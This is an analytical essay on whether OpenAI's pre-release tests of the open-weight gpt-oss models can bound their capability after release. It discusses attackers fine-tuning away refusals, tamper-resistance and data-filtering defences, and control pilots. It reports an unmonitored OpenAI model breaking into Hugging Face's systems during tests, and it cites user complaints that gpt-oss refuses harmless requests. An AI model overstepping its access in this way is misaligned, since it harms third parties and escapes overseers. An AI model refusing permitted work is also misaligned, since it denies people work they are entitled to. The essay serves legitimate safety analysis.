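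In the four pilots, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. The descriptions of the pilots do not mention malicious fine-tuning or the release of weights. If OpenAI released another open-weight model, it would have to arrange a separate assessment to give outsiders this kind of access to the simulated attack.

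## What a pre-release estimate can say about a release that cannot be undone

OpenAI and its reviewers had a few weeks in the summer of 2025 to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, with methods that didn't exist when OpenAI ran its tests.

The Preparedness Framework describes any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because the techniques and software for using models keep improving. But the case for releasing gpt-oss needs a ceiling, because most of the framework's safeguards stop working once the weights are public. The model then has to stay below High capability for everyone who ever gets a copy.

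### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Let E be the capability OpenAI measured in its best fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, and H the level at which a model counts as High. Let C(t) be the most that any attacker could get out of the weights with the methods available at time t after the release. Attackers can always go back to an old method, so C(t) can rise but never fall:

E ≤ C(0) ≤ C(t)

OpenAI found that the capability it measured, E, was below the High threshold, H. To justify the release under the framework, the capability at time t after release, C(t), must also stay below H. C(t) could exceed E because OpenAI failed to bring out some abilities in 2025, a gap of C(0) − E, or because later methods add to them, a gap of C(t) − C(0). C(t) stays below H only if these two gaps add up to less than H − E.

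Capability isn't a single number, but by the inequality, how far a model falls below the threshold matters as much as whether it does. There is little public evidence about that margin in biology. The only threshold OpenAI published is for TroubleshootingBench, its test of debugging laboratory procedures, where the biology version of gpt-oss fell short by about 11 percentage points, or five or six questions. The margin in cybersecurity was probably wider, since Wallace and colleagues describe the frontier models of the time as "solidly below" High in that domain.

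OpenAI writes that it accounts for uncertainty about elicitation, but it does not say how. It could, for example, require a model's scores to fall below the threshold by a set margin, with a larger margin for open-weight models. OpenAI published no such margin for gpt-oss.

The threshold H is fixed, because OpenAI defines High biological capability relative to the tools available in 2021. If someone pushed gpt-oss over the threshold in 2028, it would count as High even if much better models were free by then. The practical danger would be smaller in that case, since attackers would have better options.

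### Why OpenAI cannot correct a mistake

During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

OpenAI could act on this mistake because the model was on its own computers. According to its August 2026 statement, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It expanded its monitoring, which now checks a model's internal activity at every token and uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

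OpenAI has similar control over the models it sells. Before releasing Astra, it planned to retest the model against every jailbreak found in earlier rounds, run a round-the-clock programme to deal with new ones, and give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first. It could still switch the model off if all these measures failed.

OpenAI can repeat the tests on gpt-oss but can do little about the results. If a new training method took the model past the High threshold, the company could announce this, publish a safer replacement, and ask websites to remove particular altered versions. Existing copies would keep working, and they would stay legal to use because the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. Attackers might also learn from a public warning which old model was worth downloading.

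OpenAI notes in the model card that other people will decide for themselves how to keep the released models safe. A hospital or a hosting company may well do this carefully, but an attacker won't try to keep them safe.

### How an old model can become more dangerous

An attacker could improve gpt-oss after release through better training, better software, new data or help from stronger models. OpenAI tested some version of each in 2025.

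| Change after release | What OpenAI tried | What it found | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Its own RL system, and imitation of another model's successes | Large gains where the model had refused, small gains in debugging, none beyond noise in hacking | Methods invented later |
| Better scaffolds and tools | A browser, a command line, majority votes, choosing the best of several next steps | Browsing helped with obscure biology; the other techniques added little or nothing | Teams of agents, specialised security software |
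| New data | Expert and public biology sets, synthetic protocol errors, 264 hacking exercises | No great improvement in debugging or hacking | Extra pre-training, the filtered documents, real zero-days |
| Stronger models | o3 wrote training examples, and a predecessor of o3 supplied successful attempts | No clear benefit | Sharing a task between gpt-oss and a stronger model |

Better scaffolds are the easiest of these to foresee. They don't require retraining, and software written for a newer model will often run an older one too. They also address the weaknesses on long tasks that held gpt-oss back in hacking. A program can set time limits and keep a list of approaches still worth trying, although it can't supply good judgement about which to pursue.

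New training data would help an attacker most where gpt-oss lacks knowledge. A browser can often supply missing facts, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss with one. Knowledge from hands-on lab work is harder to collect, and the debugging results suggest that gpt-oss lacked it. If biologists began recording large numbers of failed experiments for ordinary scientific reasons, an attacker could train gpt-oss on examples that OpenAI couldn't get in 2025.

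An attacker could use a stronger model to write better training examples than o3 did, or could give gpt-oss only the steps that the stronger model refuses. Both methods matter mainly when the stronger model is closed, because anyone who can get dangerous help directly from a stronger open model has no reason to spend money improving gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's reasons for confidence

OpenAI has a good reply to much of this. It simulated the attack using its most effective internal RL techniques, which few attackers could match, on gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive RL. Even so, the full biology training added only about two correct answers on ProtocolQA, OpenAI's other debugging test. A less capable team using slightly better methods a year later would probably not have done much better.

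gpt-oss also becomes less attractive to attackers as it ages. Stronger open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, appeared within a year of its release. Someone who wanted to attack a company network in December 2026 would have little reason to start with gpt-oss-120b unless they could afford only a single processor. If most attackers move on within a year or two, OpenAI's estimate has to hold only for as long as gpt-oss is the best model that some group of attackers can run.

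This is the strongest answer to the lower-bound problem, but it concerns marginal risk, and it works only because other developers keep publishing more capable models.

The small training gains are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they show how far OpenAI's 2025 methods and data could take gpt-oss, and a different approach might go further. Wallace and colleagues predict that even small open models may reach High if AI keeps improving at a similar pace.

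A future small model might reach High because its developer pre-trained it better from the start. That wouldn't mean gpt-oss can also reach High, since its weights are already fixed. An attacker could narrow the difference by putting gpt-oss through a long new round of pre-training, the main technique that OpenAI didn't try.

### What people have done with gpt-oss since its release

Within weeks of the release, people had modified gpt-oss to stop it from refusing requests and posted the modified versions on Hugging Face. In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell University, retrained gpt-oss-20b to behave more like a plain text predictor, without the habits it had learned in post-training. His version would produce material that the original refused to write.

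OpenAI had assumed this would happen, so these versions don't contradict its case. They also don't show that anyone has made gpt-oss more capable. A model that stops refusing can output information it already contained, but OpenAI's own anti-refusal version was no better than the released model at debugging laboratory protocols.

To show added capability, an outside group would have to train gpt-oss-120b in biology or hacking and compare it with the original on the same tests. A score above that of OpenAI's fine-tuned version would raise the lower bound. No public result of this kind seems to exist for comparison with OpenAI's biology scores. Its absence is weak reassurance, because few groups have suitable data and a responsible group that succeeded might not publish.

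Alongside the release, OpenAI ran a public contest on the data science site Kaggle, with a $500,000 prize fund, for people who found new flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The contest covered undesirable behaviour such as deception. It could help developers who use the model as released, but it was not designed to check how far someone could raise the capability of gpt-oss-120b.

The best-known case of apparent misuse turned out to be research. In late August 2025, the security company ESET reported ransomware it named PromptLock, which used gpt-oss-20b to write parts of its attack code as it ran. ESET called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a prototype for a study.

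PromptLock shows that people can build an openly available model into malware without sending requests to a company that might notice them. It is much less informative about High capability, because OpenAI's tests had already shown that gpt-oss complied with hacking exercises, and ordinary ransomware falls far below the framework's definition of severe harm.

No publicly known attack on the scale the framework covers appears to have involved gpt-oss. This is good news but weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose the release had created a 10% chance each year of a catastrophic attack, which would be an enormous risk. The chance of no such attack in the first 16 months would still be 0.9^(16/12), or about 87%.

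Smaller misuse is also hard to count, because nobody monitors the copies that people run on their own machines.

### Protections that could outlast a release

Wallace and colleagues conclude that developers will probably need new methods to keep releasing open models safely. They mention ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and investment in making society more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

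#### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, a study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues that appeared days after the gpt-oss release, tested data filtering much more directly than OpenAI had. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. This let them compare filtered and unfiltered models that were otherwise alike.

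Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects without reducing their performance elsewhere. The filtered models also resisted retraining on biological threat material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Their resistance was more than ten times that of safeguards added after pre-training.

For an attacker with a seven-figure budget, however, this is a small amount of training. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the largest attack in the study needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. An H100 processor running at 40% of its top speed could do this in about nine hours, which would cost about $25 at the average rental price of October 2026. Even if the true cost were many times higher, the attacker could afford the computing, but would have difficulty finding hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text.

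The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. This second limitation applies directly to gpt-oss, which can browse the web. Filtering therefore helps most with knowledge that an attacker can't easily find online.

#### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make the weights hard to retrain. During training, they simulate an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model for the forbidden task, measure how well this worked, and adjust the original so that the same attack would work less well. They also train the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.

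Peter Henderson and colleagues showed an early version in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), training a small language model that could learn to identify people's professions from short biographies but was hard to adapt to identifying their gender. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, applied a related method to much larger chat models and reported that the safeguards could survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

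Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two such defences, including the one by Tamirisa and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples differently, could be enough to defeat a defence that had looked durable. An attacker would need no special insight to reshuffle the examples and try again.

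Durability tests have the same weakness as OpenAI's capability tests. A safeguard that survived every attack researchers tried could still fail against one they didn't try. A defence that makes fine-tuning ten times more expensive could still be worthwhile against people with little money, but it would help much less against the well-funded attacker OpenAI had in mind.

#### Releasing in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, its previous open language model, in stages during 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. Each release was irreversible, but the early ones exposed only weaker models to misuse and gave OpenAI some evidence before it published the strongest.

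OpenAI published both gpt-oss models on the same day. It could have released gpt-oss-20b first, or sold monitored access to gpt-oss-120b for a few months before publishing its weights. In a hosted trial, OpenAI would have seen what people asked the model to do, and outside researchers could have tried to fine-tune it under supervision while OpenAI could still decide not to publish the weights.

A delay would have had drawbacks, including lost time against Chinese competitors, and it couldn't have revealed methods invented years later. But many more people would have tested the estimate than OpenAI's researchers and three outside reviewers.

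OpenAI now gives access to the most dangerous abilities of its hosted models in stages. After a first group of testers, it planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to more people for defensive work, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI can end that kind of access if something goes wrong, which it can't do once it has released a model's weights.

#### Preparing society

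Some protections lie outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing for pandemics. These work whichever model an attacker uses.

In the Preparedness Framework's table of capability levels, OpenAI commits to contributing to better defence policies and tools under High cyber capability, and to pandemic preparedness under Critical biological capability. It lists no such contribution under High biological capability, the level at issue for gpt-oss.

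OpenAI has argued more strongly for such measures in 2026. In a cybersecurity action plan, it writes that advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help people find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. It asks governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control.

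This approach suits cybersecurity better than biology. A software company can sometimes send out a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute. An open model that helps defenders and attackers equally could therefore be acceptable in cybersecurity but dangerous in biology. OpenAI's warning about the defender's window also implies that the release date matters, because each month of delay gives defenders more time.

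### Criticism from both directions

Some critics thought OpenAI had been too lax, citing the unpublished thresholds for High capability and the doubtful status of o3, which OpenAI used as its standard for "below High". The limit of 14 business days on METR's recommendations is open to similar criticism, because a company that can never withdraw a model arguably has more reason than usual to wait for the slower experiments.

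OpenAI's defenders can answer that no amount of testing would turn a lower bound into a certain upper bound, so demanding certainty would rule out every capable open model. Refusing to release gpt-oss would also have left people with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, whose developers had published no comparable attack simulation. This is a reasonable defence of releasing under uncertainty, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the thresholds private.

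Many users on Reddit's r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own computers, had the opposite complaint. They said gpt-oss refused harmless requests and spent much of its reasoning checking whether OpenAI's policies allowed an answer. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in an August 2025 blog post that gpt-oss resembled Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained largely on AI-generated text and did better on benchmarks than in real use. He suspected that OpenAI used such text partly for safety, because a developer can keep unwanted material out of text it generates itself.

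OpenAI can partly answer this with Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, which suggests that removing the biology data did not much reduce gpt-oss's measurable knowledge of biology. Developers can also retrain gpt-oss if its refusals interfere with legitimate work, and the licence allows it.

But that reply means both groups of critics are partly right. A skilled attacker can remove the refusals, so they mostly affect people who use the model unmodified, including many with harmless requests. They are still worth having against careless or impulsive users, who are probably most of the people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous. But they add almost nothing to the argument about the worst-case attacker, on which OpenAI based the release.

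### What OpenAI's 2026 policies say about open weights

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document contains no rules for open-weight models. In it, OpenAI repeats that a one-time elicitation gives a lower bound, and adds that it applies "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI doesn't give the size of these margins or make them larger for a model it can't withdraw. The document does cover much less severe harms than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

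In the document, OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Such a record would be especially useful for an open release. For gpt-oss, the conditions might include a cheap way to restore the missing biology knowledge, or an outside group fine-tuning the model to higher scores than OpenAI did. Readers would then know what evidence should change their minds, even though OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

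The provisions for later review fit hosted models better than open-weight ones. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and won't consider an update necessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed. It gives further post-training as an example of such a change, but doesn't make clear whether this includes training by outsiders who downloaded the weights.

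The document might not cover a model like gpt-oss. It applies to models that meet legal definitions based largely on training compute. California's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, so even at full speed the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. But the reported hours may leave out some of the RL, and EU regulators can also designate smaller models. The Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold and would apply either way.

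OpenAI announced changes to the Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the changes as a rewrite of the whole rulebook. OpenAI described them more mildly, saying that it would "evolve" the framework to combine its safeguards across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that built on and went beyond the current version.

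The new version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it designated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that nobody should continue a frontier RL run without structured safety documentation. It says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, but treats that standard as an aspiration. OpenAI also said there that it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response. The safeguards it emphasises include sandboxes, blocking and monitoring, all of which require control over the computers that run the model.

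Until OpenAI replaces version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, that version will apply to any new open-weight model the company releases. OpenAI's testers would have better methods than in 2025, but the framework would still only require them to try fine-tuning the model, without specifying how far below High the result must be.
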